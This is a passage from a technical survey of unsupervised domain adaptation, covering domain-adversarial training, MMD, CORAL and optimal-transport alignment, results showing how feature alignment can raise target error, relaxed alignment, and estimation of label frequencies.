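$$\theta_f\leftarrow\theta_f-\mu\Big(\frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial\theta_f}-\kappa\frac{\partial L_{\text{dom}}}{\partial\theta_f}\Big),\qquad \theta_g\leftarrow\theta_g-\mu\frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial\theta_g},\qquad \theta_d\leftarrow\theta_d-\mu\frac{\partial L_{\text{dom}}}{\partial\theta_d}$$

For example, suppose there is one feature $z$ and the domain classifier computes the probability that an example is from the target as the logistic function of $2z$. If this probability is 0.8 for a target example, the slope of the loss with respect to $z$ is $-0.2\times2=-0.4$. Ordinary gradient descent would increase $z$, which would make the example easier to recognise as a target. With the sign reversed, the update decreases $z$ and makes the example look more like the source.

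Early in training the domain classifier is poor and its gradients are mostly noise, so Ganin and colleagues start $\kappa$ at 0 and raise it towards 1. $\kappa$ reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 halfway through. After training, only the feature extractor and label predictor are used.

Ganin and Lempitsky also connect the method to the error bound. If the domain classifier can represent every pattern of disagreement between two label predictors, the best domain classifier gives an upper limit on the HΔH-divergence. They suggest building such a classifier from two copies of the label predictor and a small network that detects whether their outputs differ. In their experiments, however, they used ordinary domain classifiers with one or two hidden layers and called the choice somewhat arbitrary. The guarantee also requires the best domain classifier for the current features, but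 training improves the classifier by only one step at a time. A high domain loss can therefore mean either that the source and target features match or that the domain classifier is not yet good enough to tell them apart.

The two opposing updates can make training unstable. Rangwani, Aithal and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Smoothness in Domain Adversarial Training*, found that instability was associated with a label loss that curves sharply around the current parameters. Steering training towards flatter regions of the label loss raised target accuracy, but doing the same for the domain loss lowered it.

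### Matching features without a domain classifier

Other methods replace the domain classifier with a formula for the distance between source and target features, and add that distance to the label loss as a penalty with weight $\kappa$.

Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This is the distance between average feature vectors that kernel mean matching reduces by reweighting examples. Here the examples keep equal weights and the network changes the features. If $k(a,b)$ is the kernel, which measures how similar two feature vectors are, then

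$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\operatorname{avg}\,k(z_i,z_{i'})+\operatorname{avg}\,k(z'_j,z'_{j'})-2\operatorname{avg}\,k(z_i,z'_j)$$

The first two terms measure average similarity within the source and within the target, and the third measures it between them. For suitable kernels, such as the Gaussian, the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

Long and colleagues started from AlexNet, an image network already trained on a large photo collection. They froze its first three layers, fine-tuned the next two, and applied the MMD penalty to each of the last three, because later layers are more specific to the original task and transfer less well. They also computed the penalty on groups of two source and two target examples instead of on all pairs. With 1,000 source and 1,000 target examples, this reduces the number of kernel evaluations from about two million to 2,000, but makes the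 estimate noisier.

CORAL (correlation alignment), which Sun and Saenko developed with colleagues in 2016, compares covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. The original version transforms the source data so that their covariance matches the target's, then trains a classifier on the result. It needs only summary statistics from the target, as *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) notes, so a hospital could supply a covariance matrix instead of patient records. Deep CORAL adds a penalty to a network's loss. Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026), in *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*, give it as

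$$L_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4q^2}\,\|C_S-C_T\|_F^2$$

where $q$ is the number of features, $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the covariance matrices, and the double bars with subscript $F$ mean the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Optimal transport, which Courty and colleagues brought to domain adaptation, measures how far one would have to move the source features to turn their distribution into the target's. A transport plan $\gamma_{ij}$ states how much probability moves from source point $i$ to target point $j$. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance moved under the cheapest plan:

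$$W=\min_{\gamma}\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,\|z_i-z'_j\|$$

A later method, DeepJDOT, replaces the distance with the cost

$$\alpha\,\|z_i-z'_j\|^2+\beta\,\ell\big(g(z'_j),\,y_i\big)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are chosen weights. The second term makes it expensive to pair a target example with a source example whose label differs from the network's own prediction.

The Wasserstein distance also equals the largest gap between the two domains in the average of any function whose slope never exceeds 1. Shen and colleagues (2018) replace the domain classifier with a network trained to approximate the function that gives this largest gap. *Deep Transfer Learning with Joint Adaptation Networks* (2016) also defines MMD as the largest gap in averages, but over a class of functions set by the kernel. These measures therefore differ mainly in which functions they allow.

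### Differences that a measure can miss

Suppose the network computes a single feature. In the source, the feature is $-1$ for one class and $+1$ for the other, and the classes are equally common. In the target, it is 0 for three quarters of examples, $-2$ for an eighth, and $+2$ for an eighth. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, but they share no values. The label predictor was never trained on the value 0, where most of the target lies.

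| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0 |
| CORAL loss | 0 |
| Domain classifier, logistic regression | no better than guessing |
| Domain classifier with enough hidden units | no errors |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 1 | 0.148 |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 10 | 0.00000002 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1 |

Logistic regression can't tell the two distributions apart because both are symmetric around 0, so giving higher scores to one side doesn't help. Ganin and colleagues used logistic regression as the domain classifier in their smallest networks. MMD detects the difference with a narrow kernel, but with a wide kernel the MMD value is far too small to distinguish from sampling noise. Long and colleagues combined several kernels for this reason.

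The Deep CORAL loss misses even simpler shifts. It subtracts each domain's mean before comparing the domains, so it is zero if the target features are just the source features plus a constant.

A good domain classifier has the opposite weakness, because it responds equally to differences of any size. For the two laboratory instruments that record 0.00, 0.02, ... and 0.01, 0.03, ..., the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum even though the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01. Once a domain classifier is perfect, its loss also gives the feature extractor little information about which way to move the features. The Wasserstein distance, by contrast, shrinks steadily as the source and target features get closer.

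But distances also depend on the scale of the features. If a network makes all its features ten times smaller, the Wasserstein distance falls tenfold and the CORAL loss falls by a factor of 10,000. The label predictor can compensate with weights ten times as large, so the penalty drops even though the domains are as easy to tell apart as before.

### The original experiments

Ganin and colleagues tested DANN on four pairs of image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits on plain backgrounds, and they made MNIST-M by blending those digits into patches of colour photographs. SVHN contains house numbers photographed from the street. They also generated about 500,000 images of numbers from computer fonts as a source for SVHN, and 100,000 images of traffic signs as a source for real signs of 43 types. The last column shows how much of the gap between source-only training and training on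 target labels DANN closed.

| Source → target | Source only | DANN | Trained on target labels | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% | 56% |
| Synthetic numbers → SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% | 80% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% | 43% |
| Synthetic signs → real signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% | 46% |

These are large gains for a method that used no target labels in training. DANN failed in the reverse direction, from MNIST to SVHN. Accuracy stayed at about 25%, the same as without adaptation, compared with 10% for guessing among ten digits. Ganin and colleagues point out that SVHN is more varied, so a network trained on it learns more general features. A network trained only on MNIST produced features that strongly separated the two domains, which probably gave adaptation a poor starting point.

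The Office collection contains 31 kinds of object, in product images from Amazon and in photographs from a webcam and a digital SLR camera. All the networks in this comparison started from AlexNet, and some of the figures come from earlier papers:

| Method | Amazon → webcam | SLR → webcam | Webcam → SLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 64.2% | 96.1% | 97.8% |
| MMD on one layer | 61.8% | 95.0% | 98.5% |
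| MMD on several layers (Long and colleagues) | 68.5% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| DANN | 73.0% | 96.4% | 99.2% |

Only the first pair left much room for improvement. On that pair, matching a single layer did worse than no adaptation.

The results on Amazon reviews were much weaker. Ganin and colleagues tested twelve transfers between books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, each with 2,000 labelled source reviews and 2,000 unlabelled target reviews. DANN beat the same network without a domain classifier on nine of the twelve and tied on one. Its average accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 76.1% for the network without the classifier, though Ganin and colleagues concluded that DANN was significantly better.

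They then repeated the test with features from an autoencoder, a network trained on unlabelled reviews from both domains to reconstruct text from corrupted copies. The ordinary network now averaged 80.3% and DANN 81.3%. Switching to the new features helped about four times as much as then adding DANN, even though they made the domains easier for a classifier to tell apart than the original word counts did. Ganin and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to contradict the theory. The result is consistent with the bound, since better features can lower source error or $\lambda$ by more than they raise the divergence, but it is evidence against using the divergence as the main guide.

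For the reviews, they chose $\kappa$ by reverse validation, which needs no target labels. They trained a classifier on the source, used it to label the target, trained a second classifier on those labels, and tested the second classifier on held-out source examples. This would have taken too much computing time for the images, so they used the same schedule for $\kappa$ in all the image experiments.

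### The case for alignment: variation that doesn't affect the label

The argument for alignment is good when a shift changes something irrelevant to the label, such as lighting, background, camera or drawing style, because a network trained only on source data may not learn to ignore it.

Suppose an MRI image has two properties: $s$, how strongly an abnormality shows, and $b$, the overall brightness. The old scanner, which supplies the source data, always gives $b=0$, and the new one always gives $b=1$. The network computes $z=s+wb$ and reports an abnormality when $z>0.5$. Since $b$ is zero in every source image, $w$ has no effect on the source error, so no amount of labelled source data can determine it. If training ends at $w=0.4$, a healthy patient with $s=0.2$ gets $z=0.6$ on the new scanner, and the network reports an abnormality that isn't there.

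If $s$ has the same distribution in both groups of patients, the features match only when $w=0$. Alignment therefore selects the right network from many that perform equally well on the source, without anyone specifying that brightness is the problem. Importance weighting can't do this, because no source image has the brightness of the new scanner. Deep CORAL can't either, because changing $w$ shifts all target features by the same amount, which leaves their covariance unchanged.

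Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, state that, in general, every predictor has the same risk in both domains if the distribution of the features and the probability of each label given the features are the same in both. Alignment methods address the first part of this condition. The second part holds in the scanner example because $s$ determines the label in the same way on both machines, but we can't confirm this from unlabelled data.

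MNIST-M fits this description closely, since its digits come from MNIST and only the backgrounds and colours differ. With handwritten digits and house numbers, DANN helped only when the house numbers were the source, although the difference between them could also be called one of style. Training may not find suitable features even when they exist.

### Uses in 2026

One of the clearest recent successes is in medical scans. *Unsupervised Adaptation of 3D CT Foundation Models for 3D CBCT Segmentation* (Miralles, Le Folgoc and colleagues, 2026) adapts networks that outline the liver in ordinary CT scans to cone-beam CT, which doctors use during radiotherapy and other procedures. Cone-beam CT has a narrower field of view and more artefacts than ordinary CT. The method trains a second copy of part of the network to agree with the first on ordinary CT and differ from it on cone-beam CT, then trains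 the features so that the two copies agree on both. This resembles the disparity discrepancy of Zhang and colleagues.

On radiotherapy scans, the F1 score, which measures how well the predicted outline overlaps the true one, rose from 66.5 to 90.0. Training on labelled cone-beam scans gave 91.4. The 90.0 is the best result from many settings, but a wide range of them scored above 88.5.

Lalor and colleagues compared the main methods on one task, identifying radioactive isotopes from the energies of their gamma rays. Labelled measurements are scarce, so they trained models on more than a million simulated spectra and adapted them to spectra from another simulator or measurements from two kinds of handheld detector. The table shows their results averaged over five network architectures. The first column gives a score for estimating mixtures of isotopes, where 1 is perfect, and the other columns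 give accuracies.

| Method | Other simulator | Lanthanum bromide detector | Sodium iodide detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 0.64 | 76.7% | 76.4% |
| DANN | 0.67 | 91.4% | 89.7% |
| MMD | 0.64 | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Deep CORAL | 0.64 | 86.3% | 86.4% |
| DeepJDOT | 0.57 | 80.9% | 84.2% |
| Trained on target labels | 0.89 | 100% | 100% |

All four methods helped on real measurements, and DANN did best on average. The validation data included target labels, which a real user wouldn't have, so these gains are somewhat optimistic if the labels were used for tuning. When adapting from one simulator to another, the methods helped little or did harm. Plots of the features were misleading in both cases. DANN visibly brought the two simulators' features together although the score barely rose, while the features from real measurements changed little visibly although accuracy rose by more than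 ten points.

How much a method helps can also depend on the classifier. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Domain Shift in Permission-Based Android Malware Detection* (2026), CORAL raised the accuracy of four boosting models by 3.5 to 5.1 points in one direction of transfer, but a random forest gained less than 0.1 points.

Jiao and colleagues trained networks from scratch on the Office images. DANN raised accuracy from 28.9% to 63.4% for transfer between SLR and webcam images, which differ mainly in the camera used. For transfer from Amazon to webcam images, it raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 16.4%. On six transfers in Office-Home, a collection that includes art, clip art and photographs, DANN's average accuracy was slightly below that of ordinary training.

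Adversarial training can also preserve some signal when simpler methods preserve none, although that signal may be of little use. In *MASH-Bench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) trained classifiers on three databases of US mass shootings to recognise the incidents with the most victims, then tested them on a fourth. That database lists the attacker's age, gender, race and mental health and the type of location as "unknown" for every incident. Averaged over the settings they compared, DANN found 28% of the worst incidents there, while an ordinary classifier, CORAL and importance weighting found none.

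It did so by flagging a large share of all incidents, and only about one flag in 500 was correct. Between 0.03% and 0.18% of incidents in that database belong to the worst category, depending on the definition, so random flagging would have been correct almost as often. When Sharma and Sharma removed the same five features from the other databases, ordinary classifiers stopped finding the worst incidents there too. The missing information was evidently a large part of the problem, and matching distributions could not restore it.

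## Why matching features can raise target error: the results of 2019

Alignment methods keep source error low and reduce the discrepancy between source and target features, but their objectives leave out the joint error $\lambda$. In 2019, two groups showed that a network can reach zero source error and zero discrepancy and still get every target label wrong, even when some classifier is perfect in both domains.

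### A perfect match that reverses the labels

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a one-dimensional input $x$. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and their label is 0 up to −1/2 and 1 above it. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and their label is 1 below 3/2 and 0 from 3/2 up. A classifier that predicts 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere makes no errors in either domain.

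Now suppose the feature extractor shifts each domain towards the other:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & \text{if } x\le 0\\ x-1 & \text{if } x>0\end{cases}$$

Suppose the features in both domains are uniform between 0 and 1, so every measure of discrepancy between their distributions is zero. Suppose also that label 1 belongs to features above 1/2 in the source but below 1/2 in the target. Any prediction for a given feature value is then right in one domain and wrong in the other, so a classifier's source and target errors always sum to 100%. A classifier with 2% source error has 98% target error, and reducing the source error further raises the target error.

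A feature extractor that computes $2-x$ for positive inputs would have worked. It folds the target onto the source instead of shifting it. The features are again uniform between 0 and 1 in both domains, but label 1 now belongs to features above 1/2 in both. Source error and discrepancy are zero with either extractor, so they give no basis for choosing the fold. If the target labels were swapped, the shift would be the right choice.

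| Classifier's input | Half the HΔH-divergence | $\lambda$ | Target error if source error is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original $x$, interval classifiers | 100% | 0% | 0% to 50% |
| Shifted features | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Folded features | 0% | 0% | 0% |

### Why the error bound still holds

This example is consistent with the theorem of Ben-David and colleagues because $\lambda$ depends on the features. For a classifier with no source errors, the bound is $0+100\%+0=100\%$ on the original inputs and $0+0+100\%=100\%$ on the shifted features. Training has only moved the 100 points from the divergence term, which the learner can measure, to $\lambda$, which it can't.

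Similarly, covariate shift holds for the original inputs, since one rule labels both domains, but not for the features. A feature value of 0.8 comes from $x=-0.2$ in the source, where the label is 1, and from $x=1.8$ in the target, where the label is 0.

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, explain why the two terms tend to move in opposite directions. Fixing the feature extractor leaves only the classifiers built on its features, which are a subset of what the whole network could compute. With fewer classifiers, the HΔH-divergence can't rise, because it is a maximum over pairs of them, and the joint error $\lambda$ can't fall, because it is a minimum. Training may still lower $\lambda$ from its value for the initial features, but not below its value for the full network.

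Researchers with target labels can check the usual assumption that the joint error $\lambda$ is small by training one classifier on labelled features from both domains. *Interventional Domain Adaptation* (2020) reports that DANN increased $\lambda$, and *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a finding that $\lambda$ was much higher on DANN's features than on those of a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network. In *Transferability vs. Discriminability*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) similarly found that adversarial training made features worse at separating the classes. So training changes $\lambda$ in practice, although none of these networks came close to the total reversal in the example.

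### Unequal label frequencies

In the example, both labels are equally common in both domains, and a good feature extractor exists. If label frequencies differ between the domains, exact alignment causes errors whichever feature extractor is used.

Zhao and colleagues prove this with the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It obeys the triangle inequality and, with base-2 logarithms, lies between 0 and 1. Let $Y$ be the true labels, $\hat Y$ the predictions and $Z$ the features.

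1. The distance between the two domains' labels is at most the length of a detour through the predictions:
$$d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_S,Y_T)\le d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_S,\hat Y_S)+d_{\mathrm{JS}}(\hat Y_S,\hat Y_T)+d_{\mathrm{JS}}(\hat Y_T,Y_T)$$

2. The network computes its predictions from the features, and no computation can make two distributions easier to tell apart. The middle term is therefore at most $d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_S,Z_T)$.

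3. Within a domain, the share of positive predictions differs from the share of positive labels by at most the error rate. For two labels, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is no larger than that difference, so the outer terms are at most $\sqrt{R_S}$ and $\sqrt{R_T}$.

4. Since $\sqrt{R_S}+\sqrt{R_T}\le\sqrt{2(R_S+R_T)}$, rearranging gives
$$R_S+R_T\ge\tfrac12\big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_S,Z_T)\big)^2$$
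as long as the labels are at least as far apart as the features.

If 50% of source cases and 90% of target cases are positive, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two label distributions is about 0.147, so the source and target errors sum to at least 0.07 when the features match exactly.

Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, give a simple argument for why matching features can raise target error. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier must predict "positive" at the same rate $q$ in both. When 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples are positive, source error is at least $|q-0.5|$ and target error at least $|0.9-q|$, so they sum to at least 0.4. A network with no source errors therefore misclassifies at least 40% of target examples.

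With the same figures, if even the best possible domain classifier can only guess which domain a case came from, the network must be making errors in at least one domain. A network with no errors in either domain would predict "positive" for 50% of source cases and 90% of target cases. A domain classifier could then answer "target" for positive predictions and "source" for negative ones, and it would be right 70% of the time on average.

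Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their lower bound isn't the tightest. In their example, the label frequencies are equal, so the bound is zero, but the source and target errors sum to 1. They also show that using separate feature extractors for the source and target doesn't avoid the bound. Phung, Le and colleagues, in *On Learning Domain-Invariant Representations for Transfer Learning with Multiple Sources*, find the same trade-off with several source domains, more than two classes and other losses. Correcting for the difference in label frequencies before alignment would remove this obstacle, but it requires estimating the target's frequencies without labels.

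### Target accuracy that rises and then falls

Zhao and colleagues looked for the effect in DANN, using MNIST, SVHN and USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. They converted all images to 16-by-16-pixel greyscale and trained the same small network on four transfers. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. *Anomaly Detection with Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes a similar pattern in another task, with a peak after about five passes through the data.

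Digit frequencies differ across the three collections, so the theory predicts a decline. Zhao and colleagues then made these differences larger. In one test, they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST, which cut their share from about half to roughly 23%, and used all of USPS as the target. In another, they used only zeros and ones and removed 70% of the zeros from the source. Averaged over five runs, the decline was stronger in both tests.

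This supports their explanation but doesn't rule out others, because they reported no comparison in which the label frequencies were equal, and long training can harm a network in other ways. Whatever the cause, the pattern is a problem for practitioners because they can't tell from source accuracy when to stop training.

### Lost information and missing overlap

Johansson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a two-dimensional example. Inputs lie in a square whose coordinates run from −1 to 1, and the label is 1 whenever the second coordinate is positive. The source covers the upper left and lower right quarters, and the target covers the other two. The network can keep only one coordinate as its feature.

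Each coordinate is uniform between −1 and 1 in both domains. In the source, the first coordinate is negative exactly when the second is positive, so either one allows a perfect classifier there. In the target, the two coordinates have the same sign, so a classifier that learned to predict 1 when the first coordinate is negative is wrong on every target input.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, show when alignment works by changing the example so that the first coordinate is always 0 in the target. Only the second coordinate then has the same distribution in both domains, so alignment selects the right feature. They give the same explanation for DANN's success on MNIST-M, where the shape of the digit is the only useful signal that alignment can match. Alignment can remove a misleading feature if its distribution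 differs between the domains, but not if its distribution is the same and only its relationship to the label has changed.

Johansson and colleagues turn this into a bound for any features $z$:

$$R_T\le\mathbb E_S[w(z)\,\ell]+M\,d_{\text{supp}}+\eta$$

- The first term is the source loss with importance weights $p_T(z)/p_S(z)$. Where the source density is below a chosen threshold, the weight is 1.
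- $M$ is the largest possible loss, and $d_{\text{supp}}$ adds up how far the target density exceeds the source density in the places below the threshold.
- $\eta$ is the extra target loss that arises because the labels given features differ between the domains. Computing it requires target labels.

Under covariate shift, $\eta$ is zero if the features are invertible, meaning that each feature vector comes from only one input. But invertible features can't make separate domains overlap, so a network has to discard information to create overlap. Without target labels, the learner can't be sure that this information was unimportant. In the example of Zhao and colleagues, the first two terms are zero and $\eta$ is 1 for a classifier with no source errors. The feature map in that example discards only which domain each input came from, which is what alignment is meant to remove.

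Johansson and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that $\eta$ will stay small if a network can nearly reconstruct the input from the features. If they are right, this would justify adding a reconstruction loss.

Their bound also shows that equal distributions are often unnecessary. If the source has enough data wherever the target has data, $d_{\text{supp}}$ is zero however much the frequencies differ. The usual measures can rank domain pairs in the wrong order. Johansson and colleagues compare a pair in which the source covers the whole target with one in which it doesn't. The MMD is smaller for the second pair, although $d_{\text{supp}}$ is 0 for the first and 0.33 for the second.

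To test this, they used all of MNIST as the source and MNIST with more and more digit classes removed as the target. Source-only training should do well here, since the source contains every kind of target image. DANN did steadily worse as more digits were removed. With MNIST-M as the target, DANN helped when few digits were missing, but as more were removed it eventually did no better than source-only training.

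They then froze DANN's features and trained a new classifier on them with target labels. It did almost as well as a network trained entirely on the target, so the features still contained the information needed to recognise the digits. $\lambda$ can still be large, because it is the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on both domains. Similarly, a classifier trained with target labels on the shifted features of Zhao and colleagues would make no target errors, even though the classifier trained on the source fails.

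### Covering the target instead of matching it

Wu and colleagues propose a weaker requirement. Instead of making the two feature distributions equal, they require that

$$\frac{p_T(z)}{p_S(z)}\le 1+\beta\quad\text{for every } z$$

The target may then concentrate on some of the source's features, as long as those features aren't too rare in the source. If 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples are positive, a perfect classifier must predict positives 1.8 times as often in the target as in the source, so $\beta$ must be at least 0.8.

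In one version of the method, each training step ranks the source examples by how much they resemble the target and aligns the target with only the top $1/(1+\beta)$ of them. With $\beta=4$, that is one source example in five. Wu and colleagues say that this isn't justified in principle for small batches but worked well.

They tested these positive rates on synthetic data, where each class formed one cluster per domain and the two clusters overlapped slightly. Source-only training reached 89.4% target accuracy and DANN 59.1%, close to the 60% limit for a network with perfect alignment and no source errors. The ranking method reached 99.9% with $\beta$ set to 0.5, 2 or 4. A network that fully met the requirement for $\beta=0.5$ could label at most 75% of the target positive and would have at least 15% error, so the trained network must not have fully met it. Other versions were less stable,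 and one averaged only 66.4% at $\beta=2$.

On real digits, they kept all ten classes in the source and either five or ten in the target:

| Transfer | Digits in target | Source only | DANN | Ranking method, $\beta=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → USPS | 0–4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 81.0% |
| MNIST → USPS | 5–9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 60.8% |
| MNIST → USPS | all | 66.7% | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| USPS → MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4% | 57.6% | 83.5% |
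| USPS → MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| USPS → MNIST | all | 49.4% | 81.9% | 75.6% |

DANN did worse than no adaptation in three of the four tests with missing digits, while the relaxed method beat source-only training in all six tests. This is good evidence that requiring the feature distributions to be equal was the problem when label frequencies differed. The last row shows that the relaxation also has a drawback, and choosing $\beta$ well requires some idea of the target's label frequencies.

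The condition also doesn't help with the reversed labels, because the shifted features have a density ratio of exactly 1 everywhere and so satisfy it for every $\beta$. Wu and colleagues call it an open question how to guarantee that training finds the right alignment, but they give one set of conditions under which it does. Suppose the target consists of connected clusters, each with a single label and each overlapping the source. If the feature extractor is continuous and leaves a gap between the source classes, it can't split a cluster across that gap. The part that overlaps the source then determines the label of the rest. For example, the source might contain small and medium-sized cats and dogs, and the target medium-sized and large ones.

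When these conditions hold only approximately, they prove that

$$R_T\le(1+\beta)R_S+3\delta_1+2(1+\beta)\delta_2+\delta_3$$

where $\delta_1$ is the share of target features that violate the ratio condition, $\delta_2$ is the share of source inputs outside the well-separated classes, and $\delta_3$ is roughly the share of target inputs that no chain of small steps connects to a source input with the same label. If source error and all three shares are 1% and $\beta=0.8$, target error is at most 9.4%. But $\delta_3$ depends on target labels, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis doesn't cover completely separate domains. MNIST and MNIST-M are separate in this sense, and so are the two intervals of Zhao and colleagues.

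### Simpler, smoother and pretrained features

Another reply is that a network with limited flexibility may be unable to learn the harmful features. In the example of Zhao and colleagues, a continuous function that folds the target onto the source needs only one bend, because it can rise across the source and fall across the target. A function that shifts the target onto the source needs two, because it has to rise across the source, come back down between the domains and rise again across the target. If the feature extractor can bend only once, the fold is the only way to match the domains without losing source accuracy. Requiring the function to be smooth would not be enough to rule out the shift, because the shift's slope never has to exceed 1 in size. The simpler function also gives the right target labels only because of how those labels are arranged in this example.

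*Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka, 2020) gives a two-dimensional example in which the label frequencies differ slightly between source and target. A very flexible feature extractor reaches zero source error and zero discrepancy, but its target error is 100%. A linear extractor leaves a small discrepancy, so its training objective is worse, but it achieves the lowest possible target error.

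Their error bound adds a term for the flexibility of the feature extractor. The term measures how differently two extractors can behave across the domains when the same classifier follows both. For the shift and the fold, the resulting predictions agree on every source input and disagree on every target input, so the term takes its maximum value of 1. The term can therefore reveal the danger without target labels. But it covers every extractor the network could represent, including those with poor source accuracy, so for a deep network it is probably too large to give a useful guarantee.

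In experiments with DANN, Chuang and colleagues kept the classifier fixed and added layers to the feature extractor. Target error first fell and then rose. With too many layers, it was 19.8% higher than at the best depth when adapting from MNIST to MNIST-M, and 8.8% higher when adapting from SVHN to MNIST. Depth had much less effect on source error, so source validation data would not reveal the best depth.

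Starting from pretrained features should reduce the risk of swapping classes, but it doesn't remove the risk of higher target error. Pretrained features already place many images of the same class close together, and a network would have to undo that to swap the classes. On the synthetic data of Wu and colleagues, every adaptation method exceeded 99% accuracy when the classes were balanced in both domains, which suggests that training can produce the right alignment even when the objective doesn't rule out a swap. However, Chuang and colleagues saw the same rise in error with depth on the Office images when they trained on features from a pretrained ResNet-50, and the higher joint error on DANN's features is also relative to a pretrained ResNet-50.

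Limiting or pretraining the feature extractor doesn't avoid the problem of unequal label frequencies either, because the elementary argument depends only on the rate of positive predictions and so applies to any network.

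## Other assumptions about the shift: label frequencies, classes and causes

Aligning the domains causes errors when their label frequencies differ, and it can match the wrong classes to each other. Researchers have therefore tried assuming that other things stay the same, such as what the inputs in each class look like or how the label depends on its causes.

### Estimating label frequencies from predictions

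If only the label frequencies have changed (label shift), Lipton and colleagues' method can estimate the target's frequencies with any fixed source classifier, even a biased or inaccurate one.

Let $\hat y$ be the classifier's prediction. It depends only on the input, so if patients with pneumonia look the same in both domains, the classifier flags the same share of them in both. In general, $p_T(\hat y\mid y)=p_S(\hat y\mid y)$. The share of target inputs with prediction $i$ is then

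$$p_T(\hat y=i)=\sum_j p_S(\hat y=i\mid y=j)\,p_T(y=j)=\sum_j p_S(\hat y=i,\,y=j)\,w_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{p_T(y=j)}{p_S(y=j)}$$

The learner can count the left-hand side on unlabelled target inputs. The joint probabilities on the right form the classifier's confusion matrix $C$, which the learner estimates on held-out source data. With $k$ classes there are $k$ equations and $k$ unknown weights. If $\mu$ lists the shares of target predictions, the solution is

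$$\hat w=\hat C^{-1}\hat\mu$$

In the pneumonia example of Lipton and colleagues, the detector initially flags about 0.1% of patients, matching the true rate, but flags 5% in January. Suppose it catches 60% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 0.04% of other patients. If a share $q$ of January's patients have pneumonia, then $0.6q+0.0004(1-q)=0.05$, so $q$ is about 8.3%. The raw 5% is too low because the detector misses 40% of pneumonia cases. The weights are about 83 for patients with pneumonia and 0.92 for everyone else.

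Lipton and colleagues use these weights to retrain the classifier on the source data. But Byrd and Lipton found that weights may have little lasting effect on a network that fits all its training examples. If the classifier gives reliable probabilities, a simpler correction is to multiply each class's probability by its weight and rescale the results to add up to 1. If the original model gives a patient a 10% chance of pneumonia, the corrected probability in January is 91%.

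This is a much easier problem than estimating a density ratio, because the learner needs only one number per class, however many dimensions the inputs have. With $n$ held-out source examples and $m$ target inputs, Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$\|\hat w-w\|^2\le\frac{c}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\log n}{n}+\frac{k\log m}{m}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. If the classifier can't tell two classes apart, $\sigma$ is zero and the method fails. Even for a perfect classifier, $\sigma$ is only as large as the source frequency of the rarest class.

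Rare classes are also a practical problem. Only about ten of the 10,000 source patients have pneumonia, so the 60% detection rate is estimated from ten people. If the detector had caught five of them instead of six, the estimate for January would be 9.9% instead of 8.3%. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend collecting equal numbers of each class when possible and correcting the frequencies later. If a classifier never predicts a rare class, they suggest using its predicted probabilities instead of its final answers, or merging classes.

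In experiments with simulated label shift on handwritten digits, the method's estimates improved faster as data was added than those of a version of kernel mean matching, which could be run on at most about 8,000 examples. Epidemiologists published a forerunner of the method in 1966.

The method relies heavily on the label shift assumption. Suppose there is no outbreak, but a new X-ray machine raises the share of healthy patients whom the detector flags from 0.04% to about 4.9%. The detector again flags 5% of patients, so the method again estimates a rate of 8.3%, although the true rate is still 0.1%. Lipton and colleagues propose checking the assumption by weighting the source examples by $\hat w$ and testing whether their other features now match the target's. Images from the new machine might well fail this test. But passing it doesn't prove label shift, because unlabelled inputs can't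 rule out a change in the labelling rule.

### Matching features within each class

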